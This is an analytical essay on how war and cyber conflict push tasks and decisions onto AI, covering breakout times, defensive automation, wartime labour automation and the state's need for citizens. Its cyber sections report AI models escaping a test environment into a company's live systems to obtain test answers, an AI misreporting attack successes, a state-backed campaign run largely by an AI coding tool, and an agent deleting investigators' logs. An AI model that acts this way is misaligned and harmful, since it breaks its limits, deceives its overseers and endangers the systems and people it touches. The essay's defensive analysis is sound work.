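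The end of a war also gives legislators an occasion to ask what the emergency changed. Cyber conflict prompts only reviews of single incidents, and even these can be cut short. The United States had a Cyber Safety Review Board of officials and company experts, which published three studies between 2022 and 2024. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were studying Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. Such a board investigates how an intruder got in, and has little reason to ask whether defenders across the country have meanwhile given software too much authority.

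### The attacker's time and the defender's

The American security company CrowdStrike (2026) tracks "breakout time", the period between an intruder's first access and the move to another system. For criminal groups it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, which the company calls 65 percent faster than in 2024, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. Salivio (2026) reports in *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* that data theft began within four minutes in one intrusion.

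With *n* and *d* again the time spent noticing and deciding, *i* the time to isolate the machine and *b* the breakout time, the defender contains the attack only if

*n* + *d* + *i* < *b*

CrowdStrike's older rule of thumb told companies to detect an intruder within one minute, investigate within ten and contain the attack within 60 minutes. A company that took the full 60 minutes would now be about half an hour too late on average.

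*M-Trends 2026* (2026), by Google's incident-response business Mandiant, reports that when one group breaks in and passes the access to another, the median time before the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Much of the fall reflects arrangements made in advance, because the first group now often delivers the second group's software itself. Such hand-offs appeared in only 9 percent of the firm's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

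Mandiant found that intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11. The 14-day median is nearly 700 times CrowdStrike's average breakout time, but the two figures describe different attackers. CrowdStrike's covers criminals, while long-term espionage and North Koreans working in IT jobs drove the increase in Mandiant's. Spies benefit from staying unnoticed, and if it takes two weeks to notice one, letting software isolate his machine without approval saves perhaps an hour out of 336.

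So the best argument for automatic response comes from fast criminal attacks, but the pressure is constant mostly because of states. The two overlap when a state wants to damage a network, not just read what is on it. Against espionage, AI is more useful for detection, which takes less authority away from people. Both companies sell defensive products or services, and their figures come from their own customers and cases.

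### What AI adds to the attack

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-known case of AI in an attack. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious use of its coding tool, Claude Code, and traced it to a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group tried to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical makers and government agencies, and succeeded in some cases, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). Anthropic estimates that AI did up to 90 percent of the intrusion work, according to Underhill's *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025).

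That percentage measures how the group divided its labor and is little guide to how good the attacks were. People still chose the targets, and Anthropic reported that the model's output sometimes described successes that had not happened. Attackers can hand work to unreliable AI earlier than defenders can because they can tolerate more errors. A group that fails against 25 of 30 targets has still broken into five, but a company would soon switch off defensive software that wrongly shut down 25 of every 30 machines it acted on.

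The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the best measurements of how quickly the models are improving. Its researchers time human experts on hacking tasks, or estimate the time, and work out the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 they thought this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 they had revised that to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. If *D* is the doubling time in months, the length grows in a year by a factor of

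2^(12/*D*)

so the revision changed the yearly growth from about 2.8 times to about 5.9 times. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then beat both trends. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, even with a cap on how much text it could process, which means the tasks have become too easy to measure it.

AISI also builds "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model has to take over step by step. A later version of Mythos Preview finished a 32-step range in six of ten attempts and a second range, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. These networks had no active defenders, and the model started with access to them. The researchers say they cannot tell how the results would apply to defended systems.

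The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's counterpart to GCHQ, describes an accident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models got out of their testing environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain the solution to their test. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such behavior, and it later paused some training. A single case cannot establish a success rate, but this one involved a real company's live systems.

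### What defenders can let software do

A network's owner can give defensive software more or less authority. Each permission in the table hands over something different.

| Permission | What people give up |
|---|---|
| Alert | A look at the activity that the software does not flag |
| Recommend | Working out the options for themselves |
| Isolate a machine | The say over whether its user can keep working |
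| Patch | The choice of when and how a running system changes |
| Change access rights | Control over who can get in, possibly including the software's own supervisors |
| Act without approval | The chance to stop any of these actions beforehand |

The first two permissions are the most common, and they limit what staff see even though they look harmless. A large network produces far more alerts than its staff can read, so software that ranks the alerts also determines which ones go unread, much as Maven's ranking does with targets. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) describes an imagined security team that gradually gains confidence in its software's ability to suppress false alarms. If the software wrongly suppressed an alarm, the team would find out only after the intruder had done something else.

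Isolation is where speed first justifies acting without approval. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real, *L* the loss if the intruder spreads, *w* the extra chance of spread while a person decides, and *c* the cost of isolating a healthy machine. Acting at once is worthwhile if

*p* × *w* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

Suppose a spreading attack costs $1 million, waiting to act on a real alert raises the chance of spread by 30 percentage points, and taking a healthy laptop out of service costs $200. Isolating the laptop immediately is then worthwhile even if only one alert in 1,500 is real. If the machine runs hospital equipment and disconnecting it by mistake costs $1 million, about 77 percent of alerts have to be real. These numbers are invented, but the same trade-off explains why companies automate isolation on office computers and hesitate to do so on machines that control physical equipment.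 Faster attackers make waiting riskier, so a smaller share of alerts has to be real to justify immediate isolation in both cases.

Operators have already taken this step on ordinary computers. Since 2023 Microsoft's Defender has been able to cut off a device or suspend a user's account by itself when it detects a serious attack in progress, and administrators can reverse either action. This combines the third, fifth and sixth permissions in the table, though only in narrow circumstances.

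Patching and access rights carry more risk because a mistake can damage the means of correcting it. In May 2026 guidance published by the Australian Signals Directorate, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, gave the example of an AI agent with broad permission to install updates. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes records that an investigator would need. The agencies also warn that an attacker who takes over a trusted agent inherits its access. Giving an agent more authority therefore increases what an attacker can gain by taking it over.

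The Five Eyes agencies tell organizations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they also call for human approval wherever "the cost of error is high", such as when resetting a system. The Australian Signals Directorate would let software run many prepared responses in parallel during a surge of attacks, but it wants autonomous actions to be narrow, approved in advance and reversible.

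Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped write the Five Eyes guidance, is preparing to go much further with a national "Cyber Shield" of AI agents. "Red" agents would look for weaknesses and "blue" ones would defend against attacks, all under the control of the organizations that own the networks. In May, Keast-Butler planned to have it running within five years, according to Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years*, but the NCSC's July outline had no timeline. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not. Detection will come first and automated repair later, according to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*.

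A June 2026 US executive order directs officials to help federal agencies, states and infrastructure operators, including rural hospitals and community banks, get AI security tools. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) also lists plans to expand federal hiring in cybersecurity, so the administration is not treating AI purely as a substitute for staff. A hospital with one IT employee will probably depend on the tool's default settings.

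### Fixing flaws before attackers use them

Defenders would need to make fewer split-second decisions if fewer intruders got in. AI can help keep them out by finding and repairing software faults, and a person can check this work before anything changes.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested automated detection and repair of software flaws in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that searched widely used open-source programs for flaws the organizers had planted, then wrote repairs without human help. By DARPA's count, the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and fixed 43. They also found 18 real flaws and produced repairs for 11. A planted flaw is easier to score than a fault in an old government system, because the organizers know where it is and have a test for the repair.

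In a 2026 British pilot, staff from nine organizations spent a month scanning their public government code with the latest AI models and reported 407 findings. The models cost £13,000 to run, or about £32 per finding, excluding staff time. The departments fixed all the critical flaws. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* identifies checking as the main difficulty, because agents produce possible findings far faster than people can validate them. One team had a person check every line that its agents escalated.

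Easier discovery of flaws can therefore add to the pressure to delegate. If AI finds flaws faster than staff can repair them, the backlog grows, and the obvious remedy is to let AI do the repairs and eventually install them. The NCSC has warned of a "patch wave", in which new flaws emerge faster than most organizations can fix them. In June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes agencies jointly called for preparation for AI that finds and exploits flaws at unprecedented speed (New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*, 2026).

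Many intrusions do not need a software flaw. Michael Jepson, who runs authorized break-in tests for the British firm CybaVerse, told Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* that his team often finds weak passwords, poor monitoring and bad configuration. Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio added that old equipment and slow patching would keep defense from running at machine speed. Their remedies are mostly ordinary maintenance, which leaves people in charge and would reduce the number of emergencies. But maintenance takes staff time, and short-staffed organizations are the most likely to buy an automated substitute.

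### When the defensive software fails

Network defence should be one of the easier functions to take back from software, because the owner can limit an agent to a few actions, log each one and reverse it. But in July 2024 CrowdStrike, whose figures support much of the case for speed, sent its security software a faulty update that showed how reversal can fail. By Microsoft's estimate, the update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks. No AI system made the decision to send it. The software had deep access to each machine, and this type of update reached all customers at once, even those who had chosen to delay new versions.

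CrowdStrike noticed the fault and withdrew the update in 78 minutes. But many of the crashed machines could not start up to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them one at a time, and it took about ten days to bring almost all of them back. Ukrainian engineers had similarly restored electricity by hand after the 2015 attack on their power grid. An action is reversible only while the means of reversing it still work. For example, a mistaken change to access rights could lock out the administrators who need to undo it.

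The outage was also easy to notice, and CrowdStrike responded by releasing such updates in stages and letting customers delay them. A tool that dismisses real alarms without anyone noticing would not prompt the same reaction. The Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to review an AI tool when its outputs become unreliable, and to test whether their defences still work without it. The test is more useful here, because a tool can look reliable for years while its owner keeps adding permissions, with no peace treaty to prompt a review of them.

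## How wartime labour shortages move civilian and office work to machines

Civilian employers in a country at war automate because workers are hard to find. The army drafts some, others die or emigrate, and companies raise wages to compete for those who remain. A machine that used to cost more than the workers it would replace can then become cheaper.

Suppose a machine costs *K*, interest and wear come to a share *ρ* of that price each year, and running it costs *m* a year. If it does the work of *ℓ* employees who each earn *w*, buying it pays when

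*ℓ* × *w* > *ρ* × *K* + *m*

If the machine's price is $100,000, *ρ* is 20 percent and running costs are $4,000 a year, it has to save more than $24,000 a year to be worth buying. The owner would not buy it to replace one worker earning $20,000, but he would if a shortage raised the wage to $25,000. If the wage falls back to $20,000 in peacetime, then unless he can sell the machine for a good price, he will keep using it, because he has already paid for it and it costs only $4,000 a year to run. A temporary shortage can therefore change how people work until the machine wears out, and for longer if better or cheaper models are available by then.

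Governments also influence whether companies automate. In wartime the state is often the largest buyer, so a company with military orders can count on covering the cost of new equipment. The state also decides which companies can keep their staff out of the army. In a 2026 survey by the European Business Association, a business group in Ukraine, 39 percent of companies named difficulty getting this exemption as a feature of the labor market, according to Capital.ua's *94% роботодавців відчувають дефіцит кадрів*. Companies without the exemption have more need to automate than those with it.

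### Threshing machines and tomato harvesters

Britain fought France almost continuously from 1793 to 1815, and at the peak its forces included 10 to 14 percent of the country's working men. Voth, Caprettini and Trew (2022), in *Fighting for Growth*, tested whether farmers bought more machines where the forces had taken more men. They traced recruits' birthplaces through army records and the muster rolls of 262 warships. To track machines, they used 4,875 newspaper advertisements for farm sales from 1790 to 1830, which usually listed the equipment. They separated machines that replaced hand work, such as threshers, from those that did new jobs, such as cutting turnips for fodder. A labour shortage should mainly raise demand for machines that replace hand work, and places that lost more men did have more of them.

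But those places may have differed in other ways, such as having a busy port that drew workers off the land. To address this, Voth and colleagues used the depth of the sea near each village. Navy captains had to find their own crews, often by force. Their largest ships anchored in about 15 meters of water and sent small boats ashore, so villages near deep water lost more men than villages equally close to the coast but near shallow water. Merchant ships were smaller, and the main commercial ports show no such link with deep water.

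Across the districts compared, one standard deviation more naval recruitment led to 0.57 to 0.92 standard deviations more labor-saving machines, with no clear effect on other machines. Two similar districts in Norfolk illustrate the pattern. Smithdon, close to deep water, lost men to the navy and had 14 labor-saving machines. Clackclose, which faced shallow water, lost no men to the navy in the sample and had seven.

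The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The estimate is several times the simple correlation of about 0.2. Voth and colleagues attribute most of the gap to poor records, since they had musters for about a third of the ships and usable birthplaces for about 30 percent of the sailors. Their count of machines also extends fifteen years past the war. In a 2026 version of the paper, they write more cautiously that the evidence "suggests" a causal link.

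Labour shortages led farmers to adopt more machines where the area had trained mechanics to repair them or a local bank to lend the money for them. Farmers kept using the machines after the men came home. In farm-machinery competitions held from 1841, threshers from the areas that had adopted more of them performed better, probably because local craftsmen had kept improving them. The war had also helped spread the threshing machines that farm labourers broke in the Swing Riots.

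The American test concerns a shortage that the government created in peacetime. The bracero program, which began in 1942, let Mexicans work seasonally in the United States and eventually supplied farms with almost half a million workers a year. The Johnson administration ended it on the last day of 1964, hoping to improve pay and employment for American farm workers. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, collected records of where the braceros had worked and estimated

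*y* = state effect + time effect + *γ* × *share* × *after*

Here *y* is the wage or the number of American workers, *share* is the Mexican share of a state's seasonal farm labor in 1955, and *after* is 1 once the program ended and 0 before. The state and time effects remove fixed differences between states and changes that affected all of them equally, so *γ* measures how the change in *y* after the program ended varied with a state's Mexican share.

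The bracero programme brought Mexican farm workers to the United States. Clemens and colleagues calculated that in a state where braceros were 30 percent of the workforce, ending the programme should have raised wages by about 12 percent if farmers changed nothing, or about 3 percent if they only bought more equipment of the kind they already had. They found no rise distinguishable from zero, and no gain in jobs for Americans. California's tomato growers immediately adopted harvesting machines that roughly doubled output per worker. The machines had existed since the late 1950s, but few growers had bought them while braceros were available. Ohio's growers, whom the change did not affect, did not switch to the machines. Five of six important crops without a comparable machine had large and lasting falls in output.

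Clemens and colleagues call the evidence on machines suggestive, and it is weaker than their evidence on wages. Still, it suggests that a labour shortage only speeds up the adoption of machines that already work, and that people produce less where no such machine exists.

### Finding more people

Employers can also hire people they had previously overlooked. The number of American women in the labor force rose from about 14 million in 1940 to about 19 million in 1944. The bracero program was itself a wartime way of finding workers, and the aircraft plants also grew by hiring more people.

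Ukrainian employers are doing much the same. In the European Business Association's survey, 94 percent reported at least some staff shortage, 82 percent cited mobilization, and 85 percent had raised pay in 2026. The association's members are hardly typical of small Ukrainian firms, but a separate study with the job site OLX Work also found a shortage at 78 percent of employers, up from 60 percent a year earlier. Half were willing to hire people without experience, and 30 percent had opened jobs to people over 60, according to РБК-Украина's *Без опыта и старше 60 лет*.

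The Straits Times' *'Short of blue-collar workers'* reports that the workforce at Biosphere, a household-goods company in Dnipro, has fallen from 800 to 500, and that about 100 former employees have joined the army. Some jobs that once took a week to fill now take six weeks. The company employs 19 veterans and pays bonuses to staff who recruit relatives. It presumably cannot afford robots for most of the jobs it struggles to fill.

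### Where Ukrainian companies use AI

The National Bank of Ukraine surveyed 649 companies about AI in May 2025 and 658 in August 2026. The share using it rose from 13.1 to 23.4 percent, according to Minfin's *Український бізнес масово переходить на ШІ* (2026). Among large companies it rose from 15.3 to 33.2 percent, according to Економічна правда's *Частка українських компаній, що використовують ШІ у роботі зросла на 10%*. A larger reported rise, from 2 to 46.8 percent in companies with a high level of AI automation, includes companies that only expect to reach that level. Ukraine's digital ministry surveyed about 200 companies and put AI use at 93 percent in *How AI is changing Ukrainian business* (2026). The National Bank's survey is the better guide because its sample covers 21 regions and many industries.

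Most companies use AI for administrative and financial work. Lyubov Yatsenko, an economist at Ukraine's National Institute for Strategic Studies, told The Straits Times that the country is short of manual workers, doctors and teachers but has plenty of accountants, corporate economists and lower-level managers. The pollster Info Sapiens put unemployment at 15.5 percent in March 2026. AI is therefore spreading mainly in work for which Ukraine has plenty of people, which is the opposite of what one would expect if labour shortages were the main cause.

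Companies told the central bank that they wanted efficiency and lower costs, the same reasons a company at peace would give. Cheap software is worth buying at almost any wage. A $300 annual subscription pays for itself if it saves more than 5 percent of the time of a clerk who earns $6,000 a year. Raising her pay by a quarter lowers that threshold only to 4 percent, so the company would probably have subscribed even if wages had not risen.

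Companies in neighbouring Poland, which is at peace, have adopted AI faster. Poland's central bank found that 42 percent of companies used AI in the second quarter of 2026, up from 14 percent at the end of 2024, according to wGospodarce's *Biznes szybko przekonuje się do AI*. That is a growth rate of about 1.0 a year on the logistic curve used earlier, against 0.57 in Ukraine. The two banks asked different questions of different samples, so the comparison is rough. War can also slow adoption. The Ukrainian bank noted that AI use varies by region, partly because of the fighting and company relocations.

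Construction gives the shortage explanation some support. The industry badly lacks workers in Ukraine and is among the fastest there to adopt AI, while in Poland it is tied for last. It is hard to conclude much from this without knowing what Ukrainian builders use AI for. World Bank analysts take a middle view in UNN's *Has AI become a salvation from the personnel shortage in Ukraine?*, arguing that AI makes existing teams more productive but does not replace the missing people.

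### Russia and Israel

The evidence from Russia is thinner. The Bank of Russia's first survey of AI use, which covered 14,700 companies, found that one in seven used it, according to the bank's *Monitoring businesses* (2026). Nearly half of the adopters used AI in marketing and sales, 35 percent reported higher productivity, and only 7 percent reported a smaller staff, according to Kommersant's *От ИИ ждут производительности*. Researchers at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow put use at 4.8 percent of organizations, about a third of the central bank's estimate. With only one survey, nobody can say whether the war sped up adoption. By April 2026, the Bank of Russia was also reporting that staff shortages were gradually easing.

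Israel called up about 300,000 reservists in October 2023 and barred most of the Palestinian workers its building sites relied on. It then recruited construction workers abroad, notably in India. No published survey appears to connect Israeli companies' use of AI with the call-up. Reservists usually return after some weeks or months, so employers have less reason to replace them.

### Government offices

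The Ukrainian government started Diia, its app and website for public services, in 2020, two years before the full-scale invasion. Diia now has more than 24 million users and over 170 services, according to Biometric Update's *Ukraine expands Diia.AI with voice-based access to government services*. In September 2025 the government added an AI assistant to the website, which can issue an income certificate during a conversation.

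A phone version, which uses Google's Gemini model, followed in May 2026. It provides proof of residence for adults and children and lets people see and pay traffic fines. EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026) reports that the ministry counted 3 million users in the first month. That June the government also allowed AI to automate some of the work of administrators in its service centers, according to Daily News.

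Although many people use Diia's assistant, little control passes to it. A proof of residence only restates what is in the state's register, and the assistant collects traffic fines without deciding who owes them. The ministry wants to go further and build an "agentic state" in which AI carries out some public services, according to PSM7, a Ukrainian technology site. It has published user counts but apparently no figures for staff hours saved, so it is unclear whether the assistant makes up for drafted officials or mainly saves citizens a trip.

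The war with Iran pushed the US military to use AI for more office work. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September that the air campaign had exposed the need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks. Croxton reports that the Pentagon is adding data on logistics, unit readiness, supply chains and budgets to Maven. The Pentagon is also exploring AI for drafting contracts and giving legal advice, with people still involved. Stanley estimated that 90 percent of the language in such contracts is standard.

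CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, studied two tasks that might be automated, resupplying Army artillery units with ammunition and planning each day's air missions over a 72-hour cycle. It concluded that software could do both faster and with fewer people, but that much of the necessary data is in slides and spreadsheets that units keep in their own formats. It recommends putting the tools into command centers during real operations so that users gain experience. If the military followed that advice, each war would become an occasion to extend AI into another part of the staff. The Pentagon's labor shortage is partly the result of its own cuts to civilian staff in 2025.

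### What the pandemic left behind

The COVID-19 emergency changed office work within weeks, without a war, and enough time has passed to see what lasted. The economists Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis estimated that Americans worked about 60 percent of paid days from home in spring 2020, up from well under 10 percent before the pandemic. By 2023 the share had settled at a little over a quarter. They attribute the lasting increase to better-than-expected experiences of working from home, and to the equipment people had already bought and the habits they had formed, which is similar to the thresher owner's reason for keeping his machine.

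Medical appointments by phone and video fell back further. Nearly half of patients in Medicare, the American health program for older people, used them at the 2020 peak, but well under a fifth did in 2023. England and Germany retired their contact-tracing apps in 2023, and schools returned to classroom teaching.

The Pennsylvania Turnpike, a toll road, is closer to the handovers that concern Kulveit and colleagues. It stopped taking cash in March 2020 to limit contact between drivers and staff. Managers had planned to make the change late in 2021, but in June 2020 they made it permanent and laid off about 500 people. As with the tomato harvester, the technology already existed and the emergency removed the reason to wait. Going back would have meant rehiring and retraining the collectors, whereas a doctor who had switched to video could reopen the surgery.

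The pandemic understates the possible effects of war in one respect, because most employees were available again once it eased. People killed in a war are permanently lost to the workforce, and many of the 5.7 million Ukrainian refugees abroad may not return. An office that automates during a long war may therefore have no former staff to rehire. However, most of the practices that outlasted the pandemic changed where people worked or how they paid, not who made the decisions.

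### Tasks and decisions

In nearly all the wartime evidence, machines take over work while people still make the decisions. Threshing machines replaced muscle, but farmers still chose what to plant. Ukrainian companies use AI mostly for paperwork, and Diia's assistant retrieves records. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a later stage, when AI also makes the decisions.

Russian banks come nearest to showing a wartime shift of office decisions to machines. The country's most important banks told the central bank in 2025 that AI handled close to 100 percent of credit scoring for individuals and small companies, Interfax (2025) reports. In those cases the whole process of reviewing and issuing a loan is automatic. People still build and check the models, decide when to launch them, and approve large or complex loans, but software makes a real economic decision for most borrowers. Banks in peaceful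 countries automate credit scoring too, however, and the Interfax report doesn't connect the Russian change with the war.

Officials in all these countries still appear to direct the war economy, deciding, for example, which companies keep their workers and what the army buys. Maven's expansion into budgets is worth watching because an official who approves spending from a list the software has ranked would be in much the same position as an officer who approves the targets it proposes.

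## Whether governments still need their people to fight a war

The labor shortages that lead wartime employers to buy machines have also given ordinary people political leverage. Governments that needed soldiers, taxes and munitions workers had to offer something in return, and many scholars trace voting rights, welfare and heavy taxes on the rich partly to that need. If they are right, war used to counteract the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because it made people more useful to their rulers. AI could remove that effect without removing the wartime pressure to automate.

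### Soldiers, taxes and concessions

The sociologist Charles Tilly gave the argument its best-known form in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), which compared European rulers to racketeers, who create a danger and then charge people for protection from it. A lord who wanted to beat his rivals had to take men, food, weapons and money from the people he ruled, and he built tax offices, courts and police to do it. Where people resisted vigorously, rulers conceded guarantees of rights, representative institutions and courts of appeal. Resistance achieved far more when part of the ruling class joined in, as the English gentry did against Charles I. Tilly meant the essay as a theoretical sketch and said it contained "no evidence worthy of the name".

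In *Forged Through Fire*, which starts with ancient Athens, the political scientists Ferejohn and Rosenbluth argue that whether elites trade rights for military service depends on military technology. Medieval lords fought with heavy cavalry, which needed few peasants, so aristocrats kept their power. Gunpowder weapons called for large infantries, and elites had to concede some rights to fill them, according to NYU Law's *A Fighting Chance for Democracy*. The American armed forces began actively recruiting Black soldiers only midway through the Second World War, when they were desperately short of men. After the war, politicians increasingly valued Black voters as a bloc.

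Britain linked voting rights to war service unusually explicitly in 1918. Parliament gave the vote to all men over 21, about two in five of whom had lacked it, and to many women over 30. Men who had served in the war could vote from the age of 19, and many conscientious objectors lost the vote for five years.

### Who paid for the world wars

The best statistical evidence concerns taxes. Scheve and Stasavage (2010), in *The Conscription of Wealth*, argue that mobilization for mass war led people to demand heavier taxes on the rich, to share the burden more fairly. The reasoning was that a state that conscripted the labor of the poor could also conscript the wealth of those who stayed at home.

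Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, tested this against the more familiar idea that poor people taxed the rich once they could vote. Using two centuries of inheritance taxes, they compared rate changes in countries that extended the vote, or mobilized for mass war, with those elsewhere. They found little evidence that the vote mattered and very strong evidence that mobilization did. Juliana Londoño Vélez reached a similar conclusion about top income tax rates, according to Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015). She counted a war as mass mobilization if more than 2 percent of the population served.

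These results may weaken the objection that governments look after pensioners because pensioners vote. If extending the vote did little to raise taxes on inherited wealth, the vote may do less for people the state does not otherwise need. But taxes on the rich are only one thing voters want, and pensions and health care kept growing in peacetime.

Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, argue that the rich expect to lose wealth in a war and so press for lower taxes. From a study of up to 18 countries, they conclude that mass war raises the tax burden on the rich only when elites lack the economic resources to prevent the increase.

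In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel makes the broader argument that only four things have ever greatly reduced inequality: mass-mobilization war, revolution, state collapse and plague. Japan is one of his main examples. The share of income going to its richest 1 percent fell from about 20 percent in 1938 to about 6 percent in 1945. But Japan was not a democracy, and its rich lost out because of price and rent controls, taxes, inflation and bombing, not because of any agreement with conscripts. War can therefore make a society more equal without giving its people more say in government, so income figures are a poor measure of the political bargain.

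### Mass armies without rights

The most obvious objection is that autocracies such as Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and Communist China raised enormous armies without free elections. Ferejohn and Rosenbluth acknowledge this, and in a passage quoted by the Claremont Review of Books they attribute it to fear, promises of economic benefits and national pride. They add that these governments still claimed to embody a more perfect blend of liberties. That offers little reassurance, because a dictator can make such a claim without granting any liberties.

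The objection is weaker against a narrower version of the argument, in which a government that needs millions of soldiers has to give them something or frighten them. Frightening them also takes people, as police and informers. The soldiers of China's People's Liberation Army in the 1940s, for example, fought after land reform had abolished landlords' privileges. They gained equal standing with other Chinese, though not a free vote. Kulveit and colleagues add that a concession can take generations to have its effect. They credit investment in education and the rule of law with helping to turn autocracies such as South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after two generations.

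The timing of voting rights also fits the war argument only loosely. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, in peacetime. France mobilized about eight million men in the First World War but did not give women the vote until 1944. War was one of several causes, and its effect depended on who could organize to demand the vote.

### Railways and the mass army

For most of history, governments could not have used millions of soldiers. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage assembled data on the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 for *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2012). The table gives the averages for years when those powers were at war.

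| Century | Average army | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Armies grew roughly in step with population for three centuries, and the share of people serving doubled only in the twentieth century. Onorato and colleagues attribute this to supply. Before railways, an army lived largely off the land it crossed, and an army of millions would soon have starved. Trains could carry men, food and shells, and the telegraph let generals command them. Later, radar, lasers, satellites and computers let armies deliver explosives precisely from far away, which made huge numbers of soldiers less useful.

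They tested the timing on 443 country-years of war with the regression

*army size* = country effect + *β*₁ × (after 1789) + *β*₂ × (after 1859) + *β*₃ × (after 1970)

The country effect removes fixed differences between the powers. The three dates mark the French Revolution, the first major use of railways in a war, and the arrival of effective cruise missiles. Armies were about 2 million men larger after 1859, with a standard error of about 545,000. After 1970 the share of the population serving fell back roughly to its level before 1859. The revolution made no detectable difference, though many historians consider it the birth of the "nation in arms". Eloranta and Hoffman, for example, credit the conflicts of that period with changing the nature of warfare in *Cliometric Approaches to War*. Their view is compatible with these estimates if the revolution changed men's reasons for fighting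 and railways later allowed more of them to fight.

A second test compared mobilization with the length of each country's railways and whether it had cruise missiles. More track was associated with more mobilization, and having missiles with less. Countries expecting war might have built more railways, which would exaggerate the effect, but other research found that they mostly nationalized existing lines. Onorato and colleagues have no similar evidence about missiles, and great powers fought few wars after 1970. The rise of the mass army is therefore better established than the reason for its decline.

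Hiring foreign soldiers was an older way for rulers with money to fight without their own subjects. In 1632 Sweden's army equaled 19 percent of its population, but only because it hired so many foreigners. In several battles late in the Thirty Years' War, foreigners made up more than four fifths of the troops under Swedish command.

### What the end of the mass army changed

Governments have needed fewer soldiers for about half a century, which gives a preview of what military AI might do to the bargain between governments and their people. Taxes on the rich fell. In the United States, the top income tax rate went from 94 percent in 1944 to 28 percent in 1988. According to EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich*, Scheve and Stasavage think the argument for the conscription of wealth lost force as memories of mass war faded. Inflation, globalization and changing economic ideas are rival explanations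 for the tax cuts.

Voting rights did not shrink in the same way. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting teenagers for Vietnam, and did not raise it after the draft ended in 1973. This is the best evidence against an automatic link between conscription and democracy. Those rights have outlasted the draft by more than fifty years, probably because people who can vote use their votes to keep them.

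Governments have also found ways to fight without raising taxes. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that American leaders borrowed to finance recent limited wars because new taxes would have provoked more opposition, according to Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable* (2019). A war that needs neither a draft nor a tax rise gives most voters little reason to ask whether it is worth fighting. The 38-day air campaign against Iran involved no draft.

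AI could further reduce governments' need for their people in war. Drones and targeting software replace some of the remaining soldiers. Unlike cruise missiles, AI could also do the civilian work that fed, armed and paid for mass armies. Ferejohn worries that democracy may atrophy if governments do not need ordinary people for any great common effort. An army of a few thousand engineers and operators would be more like medieval cavalry than like the infantry that won concessions.

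Tilly argues that European rulers who armed themselves by taxing their subjects had to accept courts and assemblies. Rulers of client states, who received weapons and expertise from abroad, did not, and their armies tended to overshadow every other institution. A government that bought most of its military power from a few AI companies would similarly depend on its suppliers, and its citizens would have little to withhold from it.

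### Ukraine: many drones and too few soldiers

Ukraine is the best current test of whether drones make soldiers unnecessary, because Fedorov credits drones with 95 percent of battlefield strikes. Ukraine still needs a large army, which President Zelensky put at 880,000 people in January 2025. That was roughly 3 percent of the population under the government's control, well above Londoño Vélez's threshold for a war of mass mobilization.

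The shortage of soldiers has also forced the government to negotiate. Parliament voted in May 2023 to lower the minimum age for mobilization from 27 to 25, but Zelensky did not sign the law until April 2024. American officials pressed Kyiv to lower the age to 18, but it refused. In February 2025 it instead offered volunteers aged 18 to 24 a one-year contract worth a million hryvnias, about $24,000, with free education and help toward a mortgage. Young Ukrainians got these terms because the army needed them and the government feared the consequences of forcing them to serve.

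Ukrainians did not get more political rights. Martial law has suspended national elections since the invasion, and the income tax changes look little like those of the world wars. In December 2024 the government raised its war levy on most incomes from 1.5 to 5 percent. Rich and poor pay the same rate, although the government also taxed bank profits heavily. Foreign aid has paid for much of its civilian spending, so it has had less need to tax its own rich. This partly fits Tilly's account of rulers with outside support, but Ukraine's European donors have also pushed it to strengthen its courts and anti-corruption agencies.

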